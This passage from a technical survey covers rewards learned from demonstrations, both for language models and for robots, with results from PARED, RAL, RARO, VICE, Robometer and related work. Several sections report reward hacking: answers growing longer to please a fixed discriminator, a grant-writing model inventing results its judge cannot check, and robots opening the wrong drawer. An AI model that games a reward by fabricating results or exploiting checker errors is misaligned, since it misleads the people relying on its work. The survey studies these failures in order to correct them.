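|---|---|---|
| lifting a block | 165 | 155 |
| lifting with two extra blocks | 30 | 180 |

TRAIL still depended on random changes to the images, such as cropping and altered brightness. Without them, its score with the extra blocks fell to about 10. The designer also has to know which frames contain no task behaviour. Early frames work for lifting a block, but Żołna and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks may have no suitable frames, for instance if the irrelevant differences change during an episode.

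### Adding observed rewards

Demonstrations sometimes come with rewards, and a discriminator that uses them has less freedom to reward irrelevant differences. Silue, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid-AIRL*, add them to AIRL's training. Their method, H-AIRL, fits f by minimising

(1 − beta) × (AIRL's cross-entropy) + beta × (average of (f(s, a) − observed reward)² over the expert's steps)

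Beta is a weight between 0 and 1, and is 0 when the demonstrations have no rewards. The two terms usually favour different values of f, so training produces a compromise between them. For example, if the corridor's expert goes right 90% of the time, then once the learner matches the expert, the cross-entropy term favours log 0.9 = −0.105 for every step to the right, while the observed rewards are 0, 0 and 1.

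H-AIRL also adds a behaviour-cloning term, with weight alpha, to the policy's loss. This term quickly makes the learner resemble the expert, so H-AIRL adds random noise to the learner's actions before passing them to the discriminator. The noise ensures that the discriminator still gets examples of poor actions.

Silue and colleagues compared H-AIRL with AIRL on six standard control tasks, with ten training runs for each. H-AIRL's policy learned faster and varied less between runs. They then trained new agents on the saved rewards. This is a stricter test of a reward than the performance of the policy trained alongside it. Agents trained on H-AIRL's reward did at least as well as those trained on AIRL's on every task. The difference was easiest to interpret on the mountain car task. AIRL's reward strongly favoured pushing right and never made coasting the best action, so new agents never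 learned to rock back and forth to build up speed. H-AIRL's reward favoured each action in a suitable part of the valley.

On the same task, a beta of about 0.25 improved the learned reward and a beta of 1 made it worse, probably because at 1 the discriminator is trained only on the expert's steps, with no examples of mistakes. An alpha of about 0.1 was enough to help the policy, while an alpha of 1 removed the competition between the policy and the discriminator and also hurt performance.

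Silue and colleagues also compared the learned rewards in two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker. The demonstrations were more than a million decisions from online games between people, with no folds, because players who fold don't reveal their cards. The researchers trained agents on each learned reward and had them play against an agent trained on the game's actual payoffs. The agent with H-AIRL's reward won 96 thousandths of a big blind (the larger compulsory bet) per hand, and the one with AIRL's reward lost 693 thousandths. Professionals consider a margin of 50 thousandths sizable.

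The poker experiment used no observed rewards, so the improvement must have come from the cloning term and the noise. There is much less evidence that the observed rewards help, since only the mountain-car experiment varied their weight separately. H-AIRL also uses the form of AIRL whose reward depends on the action, so the reward is not guaranteed to work under different dynamics.

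## Rewards learned from example answers for language models

As in GAIL, a discriminator can learn to tell example answers from a language model's own, and its score can serve as the reward. Text is easier to work with than robot control in some respects. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and an action adds one token (a word or part of a word), so the next state is known in advance. Developers can generate as many answers as they need without a simulator. Most methods also score only the finished answer, not every token, so a reward that is always positive doesn't favour longer answers the way it favoured wandering in the corridor, unless the discriminator gives longer answers higher scores.

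*Inverse-RLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) compares this approach with supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning heavily penalises a model for giving a low probability to any demonstrated answer. A model that cannot represent every kind of answer then spreads its probability widely, including over text that no expert would write. A log-odds reward instead penalises the model for writing what the expert rarely writes, so the model may produce mainly one kind of good answer.

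Their derivation calls for alternating training, but their experiments used a fixed discriminator. According to Wiliński and colleagues, the discriminator learned to distinguish a fine-tuned model's answers from the original model's, then picked the best of several answers from the fine-tuned model. Because both sets of answers came from versions of the same model, the discriminator was less likely to learn an answer's source instead of its quality.

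### Eight named features

Wiliński and colleagues' own method, PARED, restricts what the discriminator can use. It reduces each answer to eight numbers:

- scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, which another language model assigns
- the shares of five topics, estimated from the words in the answer
- the length in tokens, divided by 2,048

The discriminator is a logistic regression on these features, their squares and their pairwise products, which makes 44 inputs. Its log-odds are a weighted sum of the inputs, so a developer can read the weights and see which inputs raise the score. The reward is log D, where D is the estimated probability that the answer is a demonstration. The discriminator can do better than guessing unless the demonstrations and the model's answers have the same average on all 44 inputs. Differences that don't change these averages have no effect on the reward.

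The demonstrations came from GPT-5.1, which Wiliński and colleagues prompted to write for either adults or children. Each audience has its own discriminator. During training, the program repeatedly samples answers from the model, refits the discriminators on old and recent answers, and updates the model by a method called GRPO. GRPO generates several answers to the same prompt and computes

advantage = (answer's reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

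It then makes answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

### Recognising the author and ranking the answers

Wiliński and colleagues used the area under the ROC curve (AUC) to measure how well the discriminators separate demonstrations from model answers. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen demonstration scores higher than a randomly chosen model answer, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUC on held-out prompts was 0.833 for adults and 0.910 for children when the model answers came from GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model.

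They then used the same scores to pick the best of 16 answers from GPT-OSS-20B. A separate language model compared the chosen answer with a random one from the other 15, and preferred the chosen answer in 58.2% of the comparisons that had a clear winner. The figure was 54.1% for adults, which is not clearly better than chance, and 62.7% for children.

A discriminator can perfectly separate demonstrations from a model's answers and still be useless for ranking the model's answers. Suppose every demonstration ends with a friendly question and none of the model's answers do. A discriminator that checks only for the question has an AUC of 1, but it gives all 16 candidates the same score. A feature helps with ranking only if it varies among the model's answers to the same prompt. Wiliński and colleagues found that the 16 candidates were often similar, which left few differences to rank them by.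 GRPO has the same limitation because it subtracts the group's average reward, which cancels any bonus or penalty that all the answers share.

A control experiment suggests that much of the high AUC came from recognising which model wrote each answer. The AUC fell from 0.875 in the original comparison, with both audiences pooled, to 0.676 when GPT-5.1 wrote both sets of answers, one with the demonstration prompt and one with a neutral prompt. Some of the drop may reflect answer quality, since GPT-5.1 probably writes better answers than GPT-OSS-20B even with a neutral prompt.

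### Training with PARED

The main training experiments used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. The table shows how often a language-model judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's, excluding ties. "Direct reward" means training on the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, with no discriminator. DPO trains on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Here, it favours the demonstration over the model's own answer.

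| Training | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| PARED from the original model | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| PARED after fine-tuning | 85.8% | 65.5% |
| Direct reward from the original model | 72.4% | not tested |
| Direct reward after fine-tuning | 73.8% | not tested |
| DPO from the original model | 46.9% | not tested |
| DPO after fine-tuning | 82.0% | not tested |

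With 4,000 demonstrations, fine-tuning beat PARED when both started from the original model, but applying PARED after fine-tuning gave the best result. With 500, PARED beat fine-tuning whether it started from the original model or the fine-tuned one. Starting from the original model, the direct reward did as well as PARED, so the discriminator didn't help. Starting from the fine-tuned model, PARED improved the model but the direct reward made it worse. A likely reason is that the discriminator learns how the demonstrations balance the features, while the direct reward pushes two scores as high as possible.

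PARED's advantage over the direct reward did not hold on another model, Gemma 3-4B, where PARED after fine-tuning had a win rate of 61.8% and the direct reward had 75.9%. With Qwen on a different dataset, PARED starting from the original model reached 71.7% and fine-tuning reached 56.1%. All these win rates depend on a single judge model, and the demonstrations came from a language model, so the results don't show how well PARED would learn from people.

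PARED's gain after fine-tuning also didn't come from matching the demonstrations more closely. On Qwen, the measured distance between the features of the model's answers and those of the demonstrations rose from 0.0075 to 0.0236 during training, while the answers improved.

### A shortcut through length

Wiliński and colleagues also tested keeping the discriminator fixed during training. In the runs that started from the fine-tuned model, the fixed discriminator gave positive weights to length and its square, so longer answers tended to score higher even when they were already longer than the demonstrations. The average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, compared with 532 for the demonstrations. The AUC fell to 0.076, meaning the model's answers outscored the demonstrations about 92% of the time.

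Refitting the discriminator stopped most of this growth. Once the model's answers became too long, length counted as evidence against them. The average length ended at 648 tokens, and the AUC stayed near 0.54. The final win rate was 85.8%, compared with 58.1% for the fixed discriminator. When the researchers removed length from the features, refitting made little difference (84.6% against 83.7%). Refitting therefore seems to help mainly by correcting this one shortcut, which might not have appeared with other features. The shortcut also mattered much less in runs that started from the original model.

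### A language model as the discriminator

PARED's features carry little information about whether an answer to a maths problem is correct. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a second language model, the judge, as the discriminator. In this method, Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL), the judge receives a prompt and one final answer and outputs a single token, A for a reference answer or B for a generated one. The reward is the probability of A. The model in training writes out its reasoning before it answers, but the judge never receives that reasoning and the reference answers don't include any, so the model has to find reasoning that leads to answers the judge rates highly.

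Bou and colleagues chose the probability over the log-odds because it made training more stable. In GRPO, log-odds can let one very unconvincing answer shrink the differences between the advantages of the others. Suppose four answers to a prompt have probabilities of 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.0001. With probabilities as rewards, the advantages of the best and third-best answers differ by 0.88. With log-odds, the last answer's reward is −9.2, which inflates the standard deviation that GRPO divides by and shrinks the difference to 0.20.

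The probability also rewards matching the full range of reference answers. With the best possible judge, the average reward is the sum over all answers of

p_L × p_E / (p_E + p_L)

where p_E and p_L are the answer's shares of the reference answers and the model's answers. The sum is at most one half, and reaches it only if the two shares are equal for every answer. If the references use two solutions equally often and the model always gives the first, the judge's output for that solution is 0.5 / 1.5, or one third, and so is the average reward.

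Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, give another reason to use the discriminator's probability as the reward, rather than its log-odds, when a program can check correctness. Their method, VARL, multiplies the discriminator's reward by 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With log-odds, a correct answer in an unusual style could get a negative reward, which is lower than the 0 a wrong answer gets.

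A judge that learns too fast gives every generated answer a score near zero, which leaves the model little to learn from. RAL therefore has an update gate. After a warm-up period, the gate skips the judge's updates while a moving average of the judge's accuracy is above a threshold, usually 75%. The gate forces an update after 20 or 50 skips in a row, depending on the task, so that the judge doesn't fall too far behind.

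Keeping the judge fixed throughout training works badly. Bou and colleagues trained a model to write research abstracts using a fixed judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which compared each abstract with a real biomedical one. The reward kept rising, but 125 of the last 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters. When the judge was trained alongside the model, the abstracts became almost entirely biomedical and stayed varied, even though the model's prompt never mentioned biomedicine.

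### The size of the judge

Bou and colleagues tested RAL on three tasks with checkable answers, using the checks only for evaluation. The tasks were multiplying four-digit numbers, writing code that combines given numbers to reach a target (Countdown-Code), and working out a molecule's formula from SMILES, a text notation for its structure. For comparison, they trained models by reinforcement learning with the check as the reward, called a verifiable reward. The table gives the scores out of 1 and the judge's size in billions of parameters.

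| Task | Fine-tuning | Verifiable reward | RAL, judge the same size as the model | RAL, larger judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.005 | 0.938 | 0.861 (0.6) | 0.949 (4) |
| Countdown-Code | 0.449 | 0.858 | 0.718 (1.7) | 0.878 (32) |
| Molecular formula | 0.945 | 0.679 | 0.773 (8) | 0.816 (32) |

A larger judge helped on every task. The judge has to detect the error to tell a wrong product from a reference answer, and a small model often can't. With larger judges, RAL roughly matched the verifiable reward on the first two tasks, but it trained for longer. The judge's prompts also gave it information beyond the example answers. On Countdown-Code, the prompt included the rules for a valid solution and whether the model had tampered with the test file. The judge never had access to the check's results.

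On the chemistry task, RAL beat the verifiable reward. If every answer in a group is wrong, a reward of 0 or 1 gives them all an advantage of zero, and the model learns nothing from that group, while a judge can still rate a nearly correct formula above the others. Fine-tuning did better than both, scoring 0.945. Bou and colleagues suggest that written reasoning matters less for this task. In multiplication, the fine-tuned model had to produce the product without intermediate steps, and it almost always failed.

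### Pairs, reasoning traces and correctness labels

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) introduces RARO, which also learns from reference answers alone, but its critic compares two answers. Given an unlabeled pair, one reference answer and one generated, the critic reasons about them and then either picks one as the reference or declares a tie. The model earns a reward if the critic picks its answer, and a smaller one for a tie. Once the model is nearly as good as the expert, a critic judging single answers can only guess, and its random verdicts add noise to training. With pairs, the critic can declare a tie when the answers agree, and has to work out which is right only when they differ.

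In RARO, one language model both writes answers and acts as the critic, and a store of old answers keeps the critic from forgetting earlier mistakes. On puzzles where the goal is to make 24 from four numbers, RARO solved 54.4%, compared with 40.7% for fine-tuning and 57.7% for training with a verifiable reward. The gap to the verifiable reward was larger on DeepMath, a set of harder maths problems, where a 7-billion-parameter model reached 57.5% with RARO, 42.3% with fine-tuning and 66.2% with the verifiable reward. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy on DeepMath fell from 41.3% to 36.9% when the critic judged single answers instead of pairs, and to 38.6% when it had no tie option.

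RARO's critic was also good at ranking the model's own answers. When the critic chose among 16 answers to each DeepMath problem in a knockout tournament, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 53.6%. Using PARED's discriminators to choose among 16 candidates helped much less, probably because attempts at a maths problem differ more in quality than chat replies do, and because RARO trains its critic on comparisons between answers to the same question.

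*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) presents R-AIRL, which requires demonstrations that include the expert's reasoning. The positive examples are the expert's solutions and any of the model's solutions with the same final answer, so the classes are no longer simply "expert" and "model". The negative examples are the model's other solutions and copies of the expert's solutions corrupted by changes such as a flipped sign or an altered number. The discriminator scores individual tokens, and the reward is the log-odds, clipped to prevent extreme values.

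R-AIRL beat fine-tuning in 7 of 9 combinations of model and dataset when the best of three spacings between scored tokens was chosen for each combination. Spacing had a large effect on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where Qwen2.5-7B reached 85.8% when the discriminator scored only the last token, 38.4% when it scored every token, and 70.1% with fine-tuning. But scoring every token is better for finding mistakes. When Fanconi and colleagues inserted an error into a correct solution, the largest drop in one model's reward came within one token of the error 65.8% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance.

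Choosing among 16 solutions with the learned reward improved accuracy in 26 of 27 settings, mostly by a few percentage points. But training directly on whether the final answer was correct beat R-AIRL in all nine combinations. R-AIRL already compares final answers to label its training data, so on tasks like these a developer could use that comparison as the reward and skip the discriminator. The learned reward is then mainly useful for ranking solutions and finding errors.

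*rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also learns a reward for each token, using solutions written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It starts from maximum-entropy IRL, which compares the expert's solutions with those of an ideal policy for the current reward. Finding that policy would take too long, so *rePIRL* samples from the model in training and weights each sample by exp(reward) / (probability of the sample) to correct for the difference. It uses only failed attempts as negatives and adds correct ones to the expert data, so it needs a correctness check. In the main experiments, this check also provides most of the reward, and the learned part has a weight of only 0.05 or 0.1.

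With Qwen3-4B, rePIRL averaged 41.6% on five maths benchmarks, compared with 38.4% for the correctness reward alone and 25.7% for behaviour cloning. The model averaged 30.5% without further training, so cloning made it worse. Training a policy on the learned reward alone still improved on the original model, so the learned reward contains useful information.

The table compares what the methods need and how they did against the alternatives.

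| Method | Needs besides prompts | Against fine-tuning or cloning | Against a verifiable reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARED | example answers, chosen features, a scoring model | better after fine-tuning or with few examples | not tested |
| RAL | example answers, often a large judge | far better on two checkable tasks, worse on chemistry | about equal or better |
| RARO | example answers | better | slightly worse on puzzles, clearly worse on maths |
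| R-AIRL | expert reasoning and final answers | better in 7 of 9 cases | worse in all 9 |
| rePIRL | expert reasoning and a correctness check | better | better when added to it |

Learned rewards have the clearest advantage over fine-tuning when a task needs reasoning that the example answers leave out. Fine-tuning takes less compute, and it is hard to outperform when there are many examples and getting from the prompt to the answer requires little reasoning. PARED's results suggest that the two can also be combined.

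### Do discriminators learn more than style?

A common objection to these methods is that style is the easiest way to tell an expert's answer from a model's, so the reward may teach the model to sound like the expert without being right. Damani and colleagues saw this happen when they trained a model to fix bugs using only a discriminator. The model learned to make small edits, as human programmers do, but its fixes were not correct more often. Adding a correctness check through VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65% and kept the edits small. They also warn that a discriminator given the full text can rely on wordiness or formatting, so for stories they give it a short summary instead.

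Fanconi and colleagues tested the objection more directly by changing R-AIRL's labels. When they labelled all expert solutions as positive and all model solutions as negative, Qwen2.5-3B solved 31% of GSM8K problems. Labelling model solutions as positive when their final answers matched the expert's raised this to 56%, and the correlation between reward and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.47. Adding corrupted expert solutions as negative examples raised the correlation to 0.54. These keep the expert's style, so the discriminator can't reject them on style alone.

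The best evidence against the objection is RAL's result on multiplication, where answers are just numbers and leave almost no room for style. The judge had no correctness labels. As training went on, its accuracy fell towards 50%, but it still tended to give lower scores to answers with larger errors. Bou and colleagues argue that training works like a curriculum, because once the model has copied the superficial features of the references, the judge can no longer use them and has to find deeper differences. The results for different judge sizes fit this explanation, since small judges stopped helping or made the model worse on Countdown-Code.

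These findings are compatible because answers could vary in style more in some tasks than in others. Damani and colleagues' discriminator had to evaluate whole programs, in which the size of an edit is much easier to detect than a bug, and it started from the same 7-billion-parameter model as the model being trained. Nobody has yet shown that a much larger discriminator would have learned to recognise correct fixes.

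Bou and colleagues trained a model to write abstracts for grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health, given only the title. When biomedical researchers were shown a real and a generated abstract, they mistook the generated one for the real one 55% of the time, up from 44% before training. Five language models made this mistake only 35% of the time, so detectable differences remained. Abstracts from later in training had more coherent arguments, with aims that followed from preliminary findings. But the model had no findings to report, so it invented them, and the judge couldn't check them. This reward encourages fabrication because an abstract with plausible invented results resembles a real one more than an honest abstract without results does.

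## Success classifiers and errors that training exploits

The grant-writing model earned its reward with invented results that its judge couldn't check. Success classifiers cause a similar problem in robotics, because the robot is rewarded for any failure that the classifier misclassifies as a success. The classifier learns from labelled successes and failures. The reward is either the logarithm of its predicted probability of success, or 1 when that probability exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise.

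### What the two rewards favour

Adding up logarithms is the same as multiplying the probabilities and taking the logarithm of the product. An agent that maximises the sum is therefore maximising the probability that every step shows success. Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, point out that this suits tasks such as balancing, but that many tasks only need to succeed once. For those tasks they maximise the probability of at least one success:

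1 − (1 − p1) × (1 − p2) × (1 − p3) × …

The table compares the two objectives for a robot that hovers near its goal and one that takes a detour and then finishes.

| Behaviour | Predicted success at each step | Success at every step | At least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| hovers near the goal | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| detours, then finishes | 0.01, 0.01, 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.990 |

Hovering scores higher than finishing under the summed logarithms and lower under the second objective. But the second objective treats each step as a separate chance of success, so hovering for ten steps raises the objective's value to 0.999, although the robot has achieved nothing more.

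A threshold of 0.9 would reward the robot only when it finishes, so it would get no guidance early in training, before its first accepted attempt. Log-probabilities can have the same drawback, because a network's output may jump from near 0 to near 1 after a small change in the image. Singh and colleagues smooth the output by also training on blended images. For example, a blend of 70% of a success image and 30% of a failure image gets the label 0.7.

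### Accuracy when successes are rare

Suppose 0.5% of a robot's episodes succeed, and a classifier accepts 95% of the successes and 1% of the failures. In 100,000 episodes, the counts are:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 500 successes | 475 | 25 |
| 99,500 failures | 995 | 98,505 |

The classifier is right 99% of the time, yet only 475 of the 1,470 accepted episodes (32%) are successes. On a test set with equal numbers of successes and failures, 99% of accepted episodes would be successes, so the problem would not show up. For 90% of accepted episodes to be successes at the robot's actual success rate, the classifier could accept only about 1 in 1,900 failures.

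Training a policy on this classifier makes accepted episodes more common, whether or not they are successes. If training raised the share of accepted episodes to 95% without changing the proportion of successes among them, the robot's success rate would rise from 0.5% to about 31%, but about 64% of all episodes would be failures that the classifier accepts. Someone tracking only the success rate would miss these accepted failures.

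The mix is likely to get worse, because the 1% error rate is an average over failures recorded before training. The classifier may accept some kinds of failure every time, and if one of them is easier than the task, the policy will learn it first. The policy can also reach states unlike any in the classifier's training data, where the error rate is unknown. In an extreme case, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (*From Demonstrations to Rewards*, 2026) trained a simulated robot to fit a nut onto a peg, using a vision-language model's yes-or-no answers as the reward. The reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task in any of five runs.

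### Labelling the learner's states as failures

Fu and colleagues' method, variational inverse control with events (VICE), keeps correcting the classifier during training. The user supplies examples of the finished task, and the program repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the states it visits.
2. Train the classifier to separate the user's examples from these states, which all count as failures.
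3. Improve the policy using the classifier's reward.

If the policy finds a failure that the classifier accepts as a success, that failure enters the training data with the correct label, and its reward falls. VICE uses the same adversarial training and form of discriminator as AIRL, but the user only has to show the result, not how to achieve it.

According to Singh and colleagues, the original version of VICE typically used around 50,000 success examples when the inputs were images, and needed millions of steps of experience. They reduced the amount of new experience needed by reusing old behaviour, as others had done for GAIL.

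VICE also labels the learner's real successes as failures. If each training batch has equal numbers of user examples and learner states, and the learner's successes look just like the examples, the best prediction for a successful state is 1 / (1 + s), where s is the share of the learner's states that show success.

| Learner's states that show success | Best prediction for a success | Log-probability reward |
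|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.91 | −0.10 |
| 50% | 0.67 | −0.41 |
| 100% | 0.50 | −0.69 |

The reward for succeeding falls as the learner improves. This does little harm as long as failures score lower. The problem is more serious when the learner succeeds in a way that the examples don't show. If every example has a book in the left slot of a shelf, a book in the right slot appears in the data only as a failure, so the classifier learns to reject it. A positive-unlabelled loss corrects for unlabelled successes only if they resemble the examples.

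Like RAL's judge, VICE's classifier can learn too fast and score everything the learner does near zero. In *Self-Improving Robots*, Sharma, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) note that telling a beginner's states from finished ones is much easier than learning the task. They therefore update the classifier less often than the policy, limit how sharply its output can change, and train it on blended and randomly cropped images. They use the last few frames of each demonstration as success examples.

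They tested this on a real robot arm, with 50 demonstrations of doing each task and 50 of undoing it, so that the robot could reset the scene itself. Training took 10 to 30 hours per task. Success rates rose from behaviour cloning's 26% to 62% for hanging a cloth on a hook, from 12% to 46% for covering a bowl, and from 4% to 52% for inserting a soft peg. The policies also kept imitating the demonstrations during training, so the improvement is not due to the learned reward alone.

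Classifier rewards are now part of standard robotics software. *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a software package that takes the reward from a fixed classifier, VICE or a hand-written rule. Robots using it learned to insert a circuit board, route a cable and move objects between bins with near-perfect success, in an average of 25 to 50 minutes per policy. The circuit-board task used a hand-written reward. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) adapted SERL's learning algorithm but replaced the classifier with a video-language model.

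### Asking a person during training

Singh and colleagues also have the user label states that the robot reaches. At fixed intervals, the program selects the state with the highest predicted probability of success since the last query, and the user labels whether it shows success. Querying the most uncertain states, a common choice in active learning, worked poorly here. The policy is trained to reach states that the classifier scores highly, so wrongly accepting those states does the most damage.

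Combining the questions with VICE also addresses unfamiliar successes, because a "yes" adds a new success example. A "no" adds nothing, since VICE already counts the state as a failure. The table shows success rates on a real robot over ten trials per task. Each task started with 80 success images.

| Reward | Pushing a mug onto a coaster | Draping a cloth over a box | Putting a book on a shelf |
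|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed classifier | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VICE | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Questions only | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| VICE and questions | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The user answered 25 questions for pushing, 50 for draping and 75 for the book, which covered less than 0.5% of the robot's steps. Training took between 90 minutes and 4 hours. Singh and colleagues repeated each simulated experiment five times. Results varied widely between runs with VICE alone or questions alone, and were more reliable when the two were combined. The drawback is that someone has to be available throughout training.

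### Predicting future success directly

A perfect success classifier gives cells 1 and 3 of the corridor the same score because neither is the goal. In *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021) instead train a classifier to predict whether success will come later. This classifier serves as the Q-function, so the method doesn't need to learn a separate reward.

Let C be the classifier's output for a state and action. For a given policy, the best classifier's odds satisfy

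C / (1 − C) = (1 − gamma) × (probability that the state shows success) + gamma × (average odds at the next step)

This is a Bellman equation whose reward is the first term. If gamma is 0.9 and an agent that reaches cell 4 of the corridor stays there, the odds are 1 in cell 4, and 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729 for going right from cells 3, 2 and 1.

Nobody has to know the probability of success in each state to train the classifier. The success examples get the label 1 and a weight of 1 − gamma. If w is the predicted odds at the next step, each recorded transition gets

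label = gamma × w / (1 + gamma × w)

and a weight of 1 + gamma × w. The step from cell 3 to cell 4 therefore has a label of 0.9 / 1.9 = 0.47. A step that stays in cell 4 has the same label, whereas VICE would label it 0.

Success examples alone don't show how likely each state is to be a success. If people usually tidy objects onto a shelf at eye level, most examples will show that shelf, even if a lower one is just as good. Eysenbach and colleagues assume that the user visited states as often as they appear in the recorded transitions. Under that assumption, a robot that mostly reaches low shelves would wrongly infer that the eye-level shelf is better. Eysenbach and colleagues also analyse a cautious version that plans for the worst case.

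Recursive classification of examples did better than VICE and the other methods tested on all seven simulated manipulation tasks, with 200 success examples for each task. It learned to hammer a nail and to pick an object from a bin, two tasks on which no other method made progress. The other methods solved a simple reaching task, which suggests that faulty code did not cause their failures.

The method still had trouble with harder tasks from camera images, and its probabilities were poorly calibrated. It also produces no reward function to inspect or reuse, because the classifier predicts success for only one policy. Even without a separate reward, training still steers the policy toward actions whose chances of success the classifier overestimates.

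### Reward models for many tasks

All of these classifiers learn one task at a time. General robot reward models instead take a video and a written instruction, so that one model can score tasks it was not trained on. RoboReward, by Lee and colleagues, gives a score from 1 to 5. Robometer, by Liang and colleagues, gives a progress estimate and a probability of success for each frame. It learned from over a million videos of people and 21 kinds of robot. Some training examples pair a video with the wrong instruction and set the progress label to 0, so that the model learns to give no credit for doing a different task well.

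Liang and colleagues compared two reward models, Robometer and RoboReward, by using each to improve a pretrained robot policy that succeeded 20% of the time. The reward model's output also determined when an episode counted as a success and ended. After about 45 minutes of training, the policy succeeded 85% of the time with Robometer and 55% with RoboReward. On a two-stage task, the rates were 70% and 20%. Liang and colleagues attribute the gap to RoboReward's false positives. It often gave its top score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the episode and reinforced the mistake. Each success rate comes from only 20 trials. The models also differ in training data and in how finely they score, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of false positives.

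### When success and failure rise together

In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that Robometer makes the same kind of mistake. Their simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, and they counted a "wrong-object failure" when it opened the upper drawer instead. The simulator kept a record of what happened, which the reward models had no access to. As a control, they trained the same starting policy in the same way on the simulator's measure of task completion.

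The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of episodes and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table shows the changes after training, in percentage points, averaged over three to five runs.

| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success probability | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward's score | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's progress with its success test | +5.7 | +11.1 |
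| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer on re-rendered images | +14.1 | +1.9 |

Only the reward differed between runs, so the learned rewards caused the extra wrong-object failures. The third row uses the training recipe published with Robometer, which subtracts a penalty for each step, adds the progress estimate, and ends the episode when the predicted probability of success exceeds 0.6. In related drawer experiments, the predicted probability exceeded this threshold in 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes.

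The problem also appeared on a real robot arm. In 120 trials per reward, policies trained in simulation on Robometer's reward opened the wrong drawer 24.2% of the time, compared with 10.0% for those trained on true completion and 8.3% for the starting policy. The two sets of trained policies had similar success rates, at 17.5% and 20.0%.

A standard accuracy test would have missed this. The probability that Robometer scored a random success above a random failure was 0.850, but it was only 0.539 when the failure involved the wrong drawer. Wrong-object failures made up about 17% of all failures, and the rest were easy to recognise because the robot had achieved little. The overall figure is a weighted average:

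0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.913 = 0.850

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that has a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. With the best possible policy under this penalty,

new probability of an episode = old probability × exp(reward / beta) / constant

where beta is the strength of the penalty and the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. When the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all episodes. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall, so both outcomes should grow, even though successes score higher.

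As a rough illustration, if beta is 0.5 and every episode gets the average score for its outcome, successes rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-object failures from 14% to 23%. The measured rates after training were 27% and 25%.

This suggests recording the starting policy before training, labelling the outcomes, and checking whether any kind of failure scores above the episodes it competes with. On the drawer task, a failure competes with all other episodes. In a second task, the robot had to stack a target cube that was beside a decoy. It chose a cube by position, so stacking the decoy competed directly with stacking the target. Luo and colleagues correctly predicted which of three arrangements would lead to more wrong-object stacks. Training with Robometer's reward raised these from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two. The test was correct in all nine of their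 studies, and in seven they made the prediction in advance. It needs 120 to 512 labelled episodes, compared with 5,040 episodes in a single training run, but someone has to think of the relevant kind of failure first.

Their remedy works only for training in simulation. After each episode, the program returns every object the instruction doesn't mention to its starting position, renders the images again and has Robometer score them. Opening the wrong drawer then earns nothing. Training on these scores nearly matched training on true completion (last row of the table). Rendering the images again without moving anything back did not help. Withholding the reward whenever another object moved also failed, because successful attempts often nudged the other drawers.

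### Using demonstrations to correct a judge

Gumbsch and colleagues' remedy, Demo2Reward, changes the written instruction given to a vision-language model and leaves the model itself alone. It needs three to ten demonstrations in which a person has marked when the task is complete. The program cuts each demonstration off at every possible point, which gives many clips of unfinished attempts and some of finished ones. A second model looks at the judge's mistakes and proposes a new instruction, and the program keeps it if it raises

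(share of unfinished clips rejected) + 0.01 × (share of finished clips accepted)

The small weight makes avoiding false positives the priority. However, an instruction that rejects everything scores 1 out of a possible 1.01, so the search can get stuck on one. The researchers therefore repeat the search ten times from different starting points and keep the best result.

On a task of moving a can into a bin, the new instruction cut wrong acceptances from 26.1% to 0, while correct acceptances fell from 100% to 68.8%. If these rates applied to a policy that succeeds in 5% of episodes, the share of accepted episodes that were real successes would rise from 17% to 100%. Missed successes slow learning, but they don't teach the robot to do the wrong thing. Some of the best instructions were odd, including one that described a blue stick as red, apparently because the judge perceived it as red.

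Policies trained with the new instructions did better than those trained with the original ones in most tests, by up to 40 percentage points in simulation. On a real robot putting a lid on a pot, the improvement was about 20 points after 100 episodes, which matched training on a hand-written success rule. The search happens before training, so it adds no overhead while the robot learns.

The false-positive rate of 0 comes from the same demonstrations that the program used to choose the instruction. Also, all the negative examples are early parts of successful attempts, so they can teach the judge not to accept a can that is still in the gripper. They include no attempts with the wrong object, so Demo2Reward might not prevent the failures that Luo and colleagues found.

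### Exploited rewards and weak rewards

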